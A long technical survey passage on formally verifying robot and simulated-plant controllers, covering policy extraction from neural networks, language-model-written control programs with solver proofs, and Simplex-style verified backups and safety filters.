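Nath and colleagues also tested a learned safety filter, a network that overrides commands it classifies as unsafe. Only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs with the filter stayed safe. That figure comes from one filter on one task, so it is weak evidence of how often other filters fail. But other learned filters can fail for the same reason, which is that training had enforced the safety condition only at sampled states and nobody had verified it between them. Adding a learned filter to a learned controller therefore gives no guarantee of safety unless someone verifies the filter.

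### How far this is from a robot's main network

The table compares the sizes. Neuron counts exclude inputs and outputs.

| Work | What the verifier analysed | State variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex on ACAS Xu | 300 neurons at a time | 5 inputs per network | properties of single advisories |
| Genin and colleagues | 32 neurons | 3 | 12% of critical cells |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 64 neurons, and 64 in the certificate | 10 | convergence within a region |
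| Nath and colleagues | 16 neurons | 12 | five seconds along a fixed path |
| Kresse and colleagues | logic circuit with over 300 million cells | 4 | no violation until docked |

The VLA π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters, and OpenVLA has about 7 billion. π0 is roughly 250,000 times as large as one ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters, and roughly a million times as large as the drone controller certified by contraction, which has about 3,000. Verifying the network alone scales to larger networks, as Mitsch notes, but it can't rule out a collision.

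Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap. The docking spacecraft's state is four numbers, and its equations of motion are well known. A VLA's input includes camera images with about 150,000 numbers each, and a closed-loop proof would need a model of how every image changes when the robot moves. Nobody has such a model for a kitchen, or a formal definition of a person, which the proof would also need.

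## Extracting a verifiable program from a trained network

If a network is too large to verify, engineers may still be able to use it to find a controller they can verify. They would train the network, extract a simpler program that behaves almost the same, prove the program safe, and run it in place of the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, made this idea part of a general proposal for AI safety. They had far more capable AI in mind than a robot's controller, but the argument applies to controllers too. They want powerful systems to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Producing such code takes four steps:

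1. Machine learning discovers an algorithm that does the task.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI expresses the algorithm as ordinary code.
4. AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification.

Secure hardware would then run only code that has a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed programs will "generally not be neural networks", but acknowledge that this is controversial.

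Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code that does the same job as a trained network to perform as well as the network. In their view, networks learn so well because training can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, whereas a search through possible programs has no such guide. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, because a finished network is only one way of arranging a large calculation. They also point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

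For step 3, a language model could write the code directly, or an algorithm could extract it from a trained network. Researchers had tried extraction on small simulated tasks before 2023, and their results are a first test of the claim that performance need not drop.

### Decision trees that imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no comparisons, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in a command. Each route through the tree is a list of linear inequalities, which existing solvers handle well. The extraction algorithm, VIPER, uses the network as a teacher:

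1. The network controls the simulated machine, and VIPER records every state together with the network's command.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the machine. For every state it reaches, VIPER records the command that the network would have given there.
4. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new tree and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that scores best.

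Step 3 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the tree lets a pole lean further than the network ever did, the network's own runs contain no example of how to recover.

Some mistakes also cost more than others. VIPER therefore picks each recorded state for training with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward if the machine takes action a in state s and follows the network afterwards, and V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start. The difference is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.

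Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show why an extraction algorithm should weight each disagreement with the original policy by how much reward it could lose. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to reach a prize. A policy that always walks left differs from it only at the turning but wins nothing, while one that always walks right differs almost everywhere but reaches a second prize nearly as large. An algorithm that only counted disagreements would choose the policy that always walks left. In the video game Pong, the weighting reduced the decision tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

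| Task | Tree size | Score: tree / network | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 / 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 / 250 | never loses, after a fix |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 / 21 | small state errors don't change the command, at five states |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 / 4,189 | none reported |

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and its state consists of five numbers. The proof covers unlimited time because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again.

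The first attempt at this proof failed, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. The solver found that the paddle could miss a ball near the edge of the screen by repeatedly moving back and forth. The original network did not miss this ball, so extraction had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network missed others. Adding a comparison to the tree fixed the fault, as did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

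The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers only ten steps of a 200-step test and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network was stable in the control engineer's sense, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues got their strongest cart-pole result, a proof of stability, by replacing the neural network teacher with an iterative form of LQR. The resulting tree has a linear formula at the end of each branch, and the proof covers a small region around the upright position where a single formula applies.

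"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" does not prove that its decision tree for Atari Pong never loses, because no model of the game was available. It instead calculates the smallest error in the measured state that would change the tree's command. This took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network trained on the same task, the same calculation with the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

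*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) warns that extracted trees often violate their specifications and are hard to repair by hand without losing performance. The paper presents an algorithm that constructs a controller that always meets the specification and otherwise follows the tree's advice as often as possible. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive a taxi around a grid and collect as many passengers as it can. The constructed controller, which runs without the network, follows the resulting advice but also visits a petrol station at fixed intervals, a rule the network never encountered in training. The method relies on a finite set of states, which a real road does not have.

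### Programs with a prescribed shape

The extracted program can also take forms other than a decision tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) let an engineer specify the program's general shape in a sketch, and an algorithm fills in the rest. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed any number of if-then branches, each ending in a PID controller, and the algorithm had to find the conditions, the gains and the sensors to use.

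Searching for the program with the highest reward works poorly, because a tiny change to a program can send the car into a wall. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a network first and searched for the program whose commands were closest to the network's. As in VIPER, they kept adding states that the program itself reached. One program they found controls the accelerator as follows:

acceleration = 3.97·e + 0.01·(sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79·(latest change in e)

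Here e is the target engine speed minus the actual speed. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

An engineer can read this program and analyse it with standard tools, as Verma and colleagues did to check several properties of their programs. The programs also drove more smoothly than the networks, tolerated more sensor noise and worked better on new tracks, but they did not perform as well. Bastani and colleagues add that networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole.

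*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines the comparison on new racing tracks, along with two other tasks, Karel and Parking, and argues that the usual benchmarks are a poor measure of how well programs generalise. If so, Verma and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how much better a program performs than a network in unfamiliar conditions.

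### Shrinking the problem until a proof succeeds

VIPER extracts a program first and verifies it afterwards. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two. Their algorithm builds a program out of simple linear formulas, each with its own proof:

1. It picks a starting state that no formula covers yet.
2. It searches for a linear formula that imitates the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
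3. A solver looks for a safety certificate for this formula, in the form of a polynomial instead of a second network. A valid certificate defines an invariant set.
4. If the solver finds no certificate, the algorithm halves the region around the chosen state and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stores the formula with its invariant set and returns to step 1.

The algorithm stops when the invariant sets cover all starting states, but it isn't guaranteed to stop. The finished program checks which invariant set the machine is in and applies the matching formula.

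Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator whose position x and speed y must both stay between −5 and 5. The first formula, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant set that left out some starting states, including x = 2.249, y = 2. The algorithm searched again from this state and found 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant set covers the rest. Together the two formulas provably keep the oscillator safe from every starting state, though neither is proven to do so alone.

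The network stays in use, and the program serves as a shield. In every cycle, the shield predicts the state the network's command would put the machine in. If that state lies in the invariant set, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the program's command replaces it.

The method produced a verified program for all 15 benchmarks, taking between 41 seconds and 20 minutes for each. Each benchmark then ran 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time. Eight of the 15 networks broke their safety rule at least once in these runs. The table shows some of the results, including the average number of steps the machine took to settle.

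| Benchmark | State variables | Formulas in program | Failures of network alone | Shield interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 / 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 / 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 / 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 / 514 |
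| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 / 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 / 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure. Even for the filtered oscillator, it changed fewer than 2 per cent of the network's five million commands.

The last column is evidence against Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation. On all 15 benchmarks, the program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network, 36 per cent longer in the median case and 3.5 times as long for the self-driving car. Part of the extra time comes from restricting the program to linear formulas. A program with more complex formulas might settle faster, but it would be harder to verify.

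Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the proposal. They tried to train a linear formula directly, without a network, to keep a pendulum upright using commands between −1 and 1. Both reinforcement learning and random search failed despite a lot of tuning. With a trained network to imitate, their algorithm quickly found a linear formula that worked and could then run without the network. They did not compare this approach with classical design methods such as LQR, which also need no network.

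The eight-car platoon has 16 state variables, far too many for a grid. A polynomial can handle them because a polynomial of degree d in n variables has only (n + d)! / (n!·d!) terms. For the platoon, that is 153 terms at degree 2 and 4,845 at degree 4. At degree 8 it is 735,471, and the solver found nothing within two hours. A low degree is not always enough, however. For the pendulum, the solver found no suitable polynomial at degree 2, which has only six terms, but found one at degree 4 in 23 seconds.

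All of this work was done in simulation. The proofs assume that the equations of motion are correct to within a bounded disturbance and that small time steps represent continuous motion accurately.

### Converting a network exactly

Imitation always leaves some difference between the program and the network. ReLU networks can be converted exactly, because they are piecewise affine.

The two-neuron network that balances the stick shows how this works:

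u = −4 + max(0, 4 − 8x) − max(0, −4 − 8x)

The tree first tests whether x is below 0.5, which is when the first neuron is on. If the first neuron is off, the second must be off too, so the tree outputs −4 without another test. If the first neuron is on, the tree tests whether x is below −0.5. It outputs 4 if so and −8x if not. Two neurons could have four on-off combinations, but the tree has only three outcomes because one combination is impossible.

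*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that automatically converts a network that chooses among a fixed set of actions into a decision tree. The algorithm leaves out impossible branches as it builds the tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues prove that the tree gives the same command as the network for every input.

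The tree's size also has a proven upper limit. For a given number of inputs and layers, this limit grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. In a network with four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling the width can multiply the limit by 2⁸, or 256. With a camera image as input, the exponent would be in the hundreds of thousands, and the limit would be too large to be useful.

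The speedup in verification from converting networks to trees shrank quickly, even in small examples. On a task with two state variables, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network. On cart-pole, which has four variables, it was at most twice as fast. When the solver had to follow the cart-pole for more than ten steps in a single calculation, it failed to finish within 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours) with either trees or networks.

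Chang and colleagues propose using the tree only for verification and running the original network on the machine. An exact tree has every fault of its network, so although it can make a proof faster, it does not make an unsafe controller safe.

### Reading the algorithm out of the network

The methods so far either imitate a network's commands or list all its linear pieces. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to go further by finding the algorithm the network has learned and writing it down. This is a goal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, attempted it in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) with a fully automatic method called MIPS.

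MIPS works with recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory between items. It first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies its parameters and looks for a pattern in the values held in memory. In a network trained to add binary numbers, for example, these values were always close to one of four points. Four points can represent two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the sum and the digit to carry. MIPS then tabulated how the bits change at each step, searched for the shortest formulas that match the table, and wrote them out as a Python program that adds by the method children learn at school.

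Michaud and colleagues then proved that this program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones much longer than those in the training data. They wrote the proof by hand in the verification language Dafny. Their work is a small example of all four steps in the proposal, except that people did the last one.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already removed any task that the network could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed during extraction.

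| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of two numbers | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo a number | modulo 3 | modulo 4 to 8 |
| Sum of the most recent numbers | last 2 to last 7 | – |
| Smallest or largest number so far | – | both |
| Simple laws of motion | free body, gravity, spring | magnetic field |

The networks were tiny. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one number in memory, and the largest network needed 81.

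Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula matched it. Others stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate values. The second cause is more worrying for robots, because a controller's positions, speeds and forces are all continuous. None of the 62 tasks was a control task.

A correct extracted program can also be hard to read. Before simplification, the program for adding the last five numbers gave the right answers but used constants such as 198, 480 and 483 that had no obvious meaning. The simplified program stored five numbers and added them.

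### Does a short program exist?

One objection to the proposal is that extraction can work only if the network's behaviour has a short description. Alamdari and colleagues explicitly assume that a trained network contains a lot of redundancy and that a small model can capture the rules of thumb it has learned. This was true of binary addition and a toy version of Pong, but nobody knows whether it is true of a task such as folding laundry.

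The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a square grid in which the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. An ordinary decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. A tree that can test a weighted sum of both coordinates needs three nodes for a grid of any size. The half-cheetah's 9,757 nodes may therefore partly reflect the wrong choice of language, and they don't show that running has no short description.

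A long program can still be verified. Kresse and colleagues certified a docking controller with over 300 million cells, and the terminal-set proof for MPC covers billions of regions. A verifier needs a manageable reason why the controller is safe, and designers can build one into a long program. A program extracted by imitation has such a reason only by chance, unless the extraction also searches for a proof, as Zhu and colleagues' method does.

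Their results also suggest that keeping a system safe may take a much shorter program than controlling it well. One linear formula kept the eight-car platoon safe, but the network drove it better. They mention earlier experiments in which a linear controller could keep a robot standing but could not learn to make it walk efficiently. Extraction may therefore be more useful for producing a backup for the network than a replacement.

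All the verified programs here took a few exact numbers as input. Even the Atari Pong tree took the positions of the ball and paddle from separate software that had processed the image. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians, the proposal fails at step 2, before extraction begins, because nobody can write the specification.

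## Controllers written as code by language models

Extraction needs a trained network to imitate. A language model can write a controller as ordinary code without one, starting from a description of the task and the available measurements. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The language model writes a program that turns measurements into commands.
2. A numerical search adjusts the program's constants, such as gains and thresholds, by trying many values in a simulator.
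3. The program controls the simulated machine, and the simulator calculates a reward.
4. The language model receives the program and its results and writes a new version.

At the end, the researchers keep the best program. Only that program runs on the machine, so the controller is non-learned even though a neural network wrote it. Some versions of the method leave out step 2 or step 4.

### Separating structure from numbers

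Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its constants. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) measured how much a numerical search for the constants helps in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*. Their software replaces every number in a generated program with a parameter. An optimiser then changes the parameters slightly at random, keeps the new values if the reward rises, and repeats this 100 times. The table shows the rewards with and without this tuning. The maximum reward is about 1,000, which in the three walking tasks would require a speed of 10 metres per second.

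| Simulated task | State variables | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 2 | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 8 | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 18 | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 36 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 (four legs), walking backwards | 36 | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped most on the robots with the most state variables. All five final programs had fewer than 35 lines, and the language model was small enough to run on two gaming graphics cards.

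Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, separate structure and numbers more strictly when a machine needs continuous commands. Their controllers have the form

u = clip( W·φ(o, t), u_min, u_max )

φ(o, t) is a list of quantities that the program computes from the observation o and the time step t. The language model writes the code for φ, and a random search fits the weight matrix W. The clip function keeps each command within the motor's limits.

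For the half-cheetah, a simulated runner with six motors, the language model wrote 14 terms, including the body's pitch, its forward speed, the product of the two and a rhythm, sin(0.3t). The search then fitted 84 weights, one for each term in each motor's formula. Because the search changes every weight by the same amount, the software first rescales the terms to a similar size. The largest fitted weights were mostly on terms that describe the robot's current state, so this controller relies much less on rhythm than the sine-wave oscillators did.

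In this version, the researchers give the language model 40 recorded steps of random movement with the reward for each, but no feedback on how well its terms performed. The model writes six lists of terms, and the researchers keep the list that works best after fitting.

### Results in games

In games with a few discrete actions, the language model writes the complete program, including its constants, and revises it after each episode. Separate software turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities, and the program receives this list instead of the image.

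One of the programs for Atari Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and held still within 8 pixels of it. It lost by 8 points. The recorded game showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, and the language model changed the target to

target height = ball height + 5 × (change in ball height per time step)

It also reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. The new program won the next game by 18 points. Anyone who reads the rule can also see a weakness. It ignores bounces, so if the ball is about to hit the top or bottom wall, it aims at a point beyond the wall.

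Producing this program took seven calls to the language model and 25,312 game steps. Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on six Atari games. Their method used fewer than 60,000 steps on most games, and its programs beat PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO beat the programs at Pong, Breakout and Freeway but lost at Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs' scores are the best of up to 20 episodes in each run, so their average play may be worse.

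Revisions often made a program worse. In 72 per cent of the 360 episodes, the program scored below the best one already found in that run, so the search has to store the best program so far.

The finished programs are fast. The table shows the median time to choose an action.

| Controller | Time per action |
|---|---|
| Synthesised program | 11.4 µs |
| PPO network | 76.5 µs |
| Planning with a simulator written by a language model | 46 ms |
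| Language model choosing each action itself | 1.29 s |

The program's speed advantage over the PPO network would hardly matter in a robot, because both run in well under the millisecond that a 1,000 Hz control loop allows for each step. A language model that chooses each action itself is even slower than Alpamayo 1.5 and far too slow for balancing or driving.

Another experiment changed the physics in Flappy Bird, a game in which the player makes a bird flap to stay in the air and pass through gaps between pipes. The programs coped with stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps without any adjustment. In three of five cases where they failed, refitting only the constants let them survive the full 20,000 steps.

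Refitting the program's constants did not help when gravity was reversed. The printed program flaps when the bird drops below a target height, and new constants can move the target but can't change that rule. A robot's program could fail in the same way if a change in the system it controls made the program's structure wrong, whereas a somewhat heavier load might only require new gains.

### Results on simulated robots

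Ahmed and colleagues test their synthesised controllers on ten simulated control tasks. The only RL results they compare with on these tasks are published scores for CQL, an algorithm that learns from recorded data. The synthesised controllers beat CQL on all ten, but CQL is a weak baseline here. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) lists published PPO scores for four of the same robots.

| Simulated robot | Synthesised program | CQL | PPO |
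|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,155 | 137 | 1,679 to 2,647 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,389 | 278 | 4,831 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,004 | 998 | 6,156 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 393 | 6,869 |

The PPO scores come from other researchers, who certainly used different training budgets and possibly different simulator versions, but the gap is too large for simulator versions alone to explain. On the half-cheetah, the synthesised program scored 3,959, above the oscillators' 2,400 but well below the 10,538 that the RL algorithm SAC reached.

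The scores also overstate how well some of the programs move the robots. The hopper, walker and humanoid earn a reward in every step for not falling, and the search found programs that mostly just keep them upright. In 1,000 steps, the hopper moved only 1.46 metres and the walker 3.12 metres, while the humanoid ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The half-cheetah earns nothing for staying upright, and its program moved it 213 metres.

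Ahmed and colleagues did not verify any of these controllers.

### Rolling steel

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with proofs. The simulated task is hot steel rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab in several passes until it reaches a target thickness. For each pass, the controller chooses the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The steel should also end up with the right temperature and grain size, and the force and torque should stay within the mill's limits.

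In each round, the language model proposed three strategies in words, chose one, wrote it as a Python program and received detailed results from eight simulated jobs. The table compares the best program from 52 searches with a hand-written one.

| Measure | Hand-written | Best synthesised |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, 8 jobs used in the search | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Mean reward, 81 test jobs | 46.7 | 60.9 |
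| Mean temperature error | 38.8 K | 7.7 K |
| Mean grain size error | 7.8 µm | 6.3 µm |
| Force limit violations in the 81 jobs | 3 | 2 |
| Torque limit violations in the 81 jobs | 1 | 11 |

The hand-written program has three simple rules and a fixed waiting time of 10 seconds. Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful engineer could narrow the gap. They did not compare with RL.

The synthesised program earned more reward but broke the force and torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. Violations reduced the reward but were not ruled out, so a program could still score higher by breaking the limits if that produced better steel.

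### What the proofs covered

The researchers then audited 174 synthesised programs with Z3, a solver that searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If Z3 establishes that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the permitted range. It proved three properties for all 174 programs:

- The controller never requests a reduction that would make the slab thinner than the target.
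- It never requests more than the mill's limit for one pass.
- It never requests a negative reduction.

The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. It was this easy because the simulator gives every program a mask, a list of the currently allowed reductions, which excludes requests that break these rules. Z3 shows that any reduction within the mask has the three properties, and random tests check that the program stays within the mask. The result therefore depends more on the mask than on the programs, and even a program with a reward of 12.6 passed.

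None of the three properties limits force or torque, because they concern only the controller's requests. A proof about torque would also need a model of how the hot steel resists the rollers. Similarly, proving that a network outputs "brake" does not prove that the car stops in time. The proofs also assume that the program finishes normally. Some of the programs crashed when the limit per pass was 60 mm, outside the audited range of 20 to 50 mm.

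### A safe controller that stopped working

On 42 jobs outside the usual range, the best program failed to finish five, while the simple hand-written one failed to finish two. In one of the five, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm:

1. The program has a finishing rule that removes all the remaining thickness if the mask allows it. The slab still had to lose 3.400015 mm, and the mask allowed 3.4 mm, so the rule did not apply.
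2. Another rule requested a reduction of 0.5 mm.
3. The simulated mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same.
4. In the next pass, the program received the same measurements and made the same request, until the job ran out of passes.

This stall violates none of the three proved properties, because a slab that stops getting thinner can't become too thin. The jobs used in the search had not revealed it either. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more property would have caught it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the program must request at least 1 mm.

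A program with that property may still not finish a job. A program that always removed exactly 1 mm would satisfy the property, but it would need 98 passes to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, and the simulator allows only 25. A complete specification would require every permitted job to reach its target within 25 passes, and proving that involves following the slab from pass to pass. A solver can check a property for every input, but someone has to think of the property first, and the researchers thought of it after seeing the failure.

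The researchers reduced the problem by selecting four programs from the same search, simulating each job with all of them and using the best result. This left only one of the 42 jobs unfinished. The method works for steel because simulating a job takes less than a second and the slab can be left until it finishes, but a robot that has started to fall doesn't have time to run the simulations.

The audit software also had faults. When it could not translate an assignment in a program, it sometimes kept the variable's old value. This produced invalid proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. For a 5 mm target, the best program requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Another check compared a formula with itself, so all 174 programs passed. After the researchers corrected the check, Z3 proved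 the property for only 98.

### A guarantee based on sampling

Curcio and colleagues call their controllers formally verified, but they mean something weaker than a proof about every state. Their controllers are neural networks, and they use no language model, although the same test would work on a program. The method alternates between two stages:

1. An optimiser improves the controller on a limited set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
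2. The software tests the controller on new random scenarios. If any of them breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward, it joins the set and the optimiser continues.

The method stops when a long enough series of tests produces no failure. It then guarantees, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that the controller has at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safety rule or falling short of the stated reward in a random scenario.

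Curcio and colleagues report that their controllers passed well over 1,000 tests in a row. A controller that failed in 1 per cent of scenarios would pass 459 independent tests in a row slightly less than 1 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies to a vehicle that drives a million miles without a failure.

The simulated humanoid has a guaranteed reward of 12,240, higher than the average reward of any of the ten RL algorithms it was compared with. Only six of 25 published RL policies passed a test of safety alone. Training the humanoid took about 10,900 processor hours, spread over up to 1,000 processors, whereas the RL algorithms took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

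The certificate allows a fall in up to one scenario in 100, so it does not support the paper's claim that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. It also covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator's distribution, and the researchers have not yet tested a controller on a real robot.

### Readable, tested and verified code

Researchers often present readable code as if it were nearly verified. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program landed successfully in 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 60 per cent for PPO after about the same number of simulation steps, but its average reward was 144, lower than PPO's 214. If the success rates come from the ten episodes used to score each program, they differ by one landing. Guo and colleagues write that engineers can formally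 verify such programs, but they report no proof.

An engineer reading their simplified listing can see in seconds that, at every height, the program first checks whether the craft is falling too fast and, if so, fires the main engine whatever the craft's tilt. The engineer can't tell from the code alone whether a tilted craft would then drift off the landing pad, because that depends on its mass, thrust and speed, which are not in the code.

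Short code can also be misleading. In the ball-and-cup program by Bosio and colleagues, one correction applies only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition is always true and has no effect. The numerical search probably pushed a sensible threshold below zero. A careful reader can find and delete the condition, which would be much harder with a fault in a network's weights.

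Tests show how the program and the simulated plant behave together, even if no one can read the code, but only in the sampled situations. Verification covers every state that the system model allows, and a language model can help with it too.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have the language model propose a control law together with a certificate of safety. In one example, the plant has two state variables:

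dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Both commands must lie between −1 and 1. The language model proposed

u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

The proof consists of four statements:

1. The commands stay within their limits. (In fact they never exceed 0.5 in either direction.)
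2. B is at least zero in every starting state.
3. B is negative in every unsafe state.
4. Wherever B is zero, it is increasing.

B is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the fourth statement means the state can't cross that circle from the inside. Solvers proved the first three statements but ran out of time on the fourth, which contains a cosine. The language model then wrote a proof for the proof assistant Lean, which accepted the third attempt. That proof shows that B grows at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

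Nobody has to trust the language model, because a wrong control law or proof fails the check. The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one attempt. Some of these systems need a certificate but no controller.

Cao and colleagues start from equations for the plant, whereas the searches for game, robot and steel programs need only a simulator that returns a reward. To verify a walking program in the same way, someone would have to write equations for how the feet strike and slide on the ground, then find a certificate that holds through every contact.

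## A verified backup or filter around a learned controller

A walking robot's contacts are hard to model in a proof, and a network with billions of parameters is too large to verify. Both problems become easier if the proof does not have to cover the main controller. Engineers can keep the unverified network and place a small verified component between it and the actuators. This component passes along the network's safe commands and overrides the rest.

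Hobbs and colleagues call this run time assurance. Its main advantage is that the proof does not depend on the network, so using a larger network does not make the proof harder, and retraining does not require a new one. The proof still requires a model of the plant and trustworthy measurements.

### The Simplex cycle

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in 2001. It has an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller and a verified switch. In every control period:

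1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The switch uses a model of the plant to predict the state at the end of the period if that command goes ahead.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the plant safe from the predicted state.
4. If so, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the backup's command goes there instead.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. The backup always keeps the plant inside this region, and the network's command is applied only if the plant will still be inside it one period later. A plant that starts in the region therefore stays there, whatever the network does. The shields that Zhu and colleagues synthesised from trained networks work in much the same way.

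For a car, the simplest backup is full braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.3 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the control period is 0.1 seconds. The table shows what the switch calculates for different proposals.

| Proposed command | Gap after 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.29 m | 10.40 m | backup brakes |
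| Hold speed | 10.30 m | 10.00 m | command passes |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 10.31 m | 9.60 m | command passes |

This applies the earlier condition for accelerating to any command the network might propose. The backup only has to stop the car, not steer through traffic or find a parking space, so it can be simple enough to verify.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). This would be impractical for a delivery robot, which would need a person after every intervention.

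Handing control back to the network as soon as the check passes also causes rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose a car is following a slow lorry and the network keeps commanding acceleration. The backup brakes for one period, which widens the gap slightly. The check then passes, the car accelerates, and the next check fails. The car alternates between accelerating and full braking several times a second, which wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for the passengers. Rapid switching can even make a machine unstable when each controller is stable by itself.

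Designers avoid this by making the condition for handing back stricter than the condition for taking over:

- **Distance.** The backup keeps control until the plant is well inside the recoverable region.
- **Prediction.** The switch simulates the network for some time ahead and hands back only if the network would not trigger another takeover in that time.
- **Dwell time.** The backup keeps control for a fixed minimum time, long enough for the plant to settle.

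This choice affects how much of the time the network drives. Phan and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect safety, because the switch keeps checking every command after the handover.

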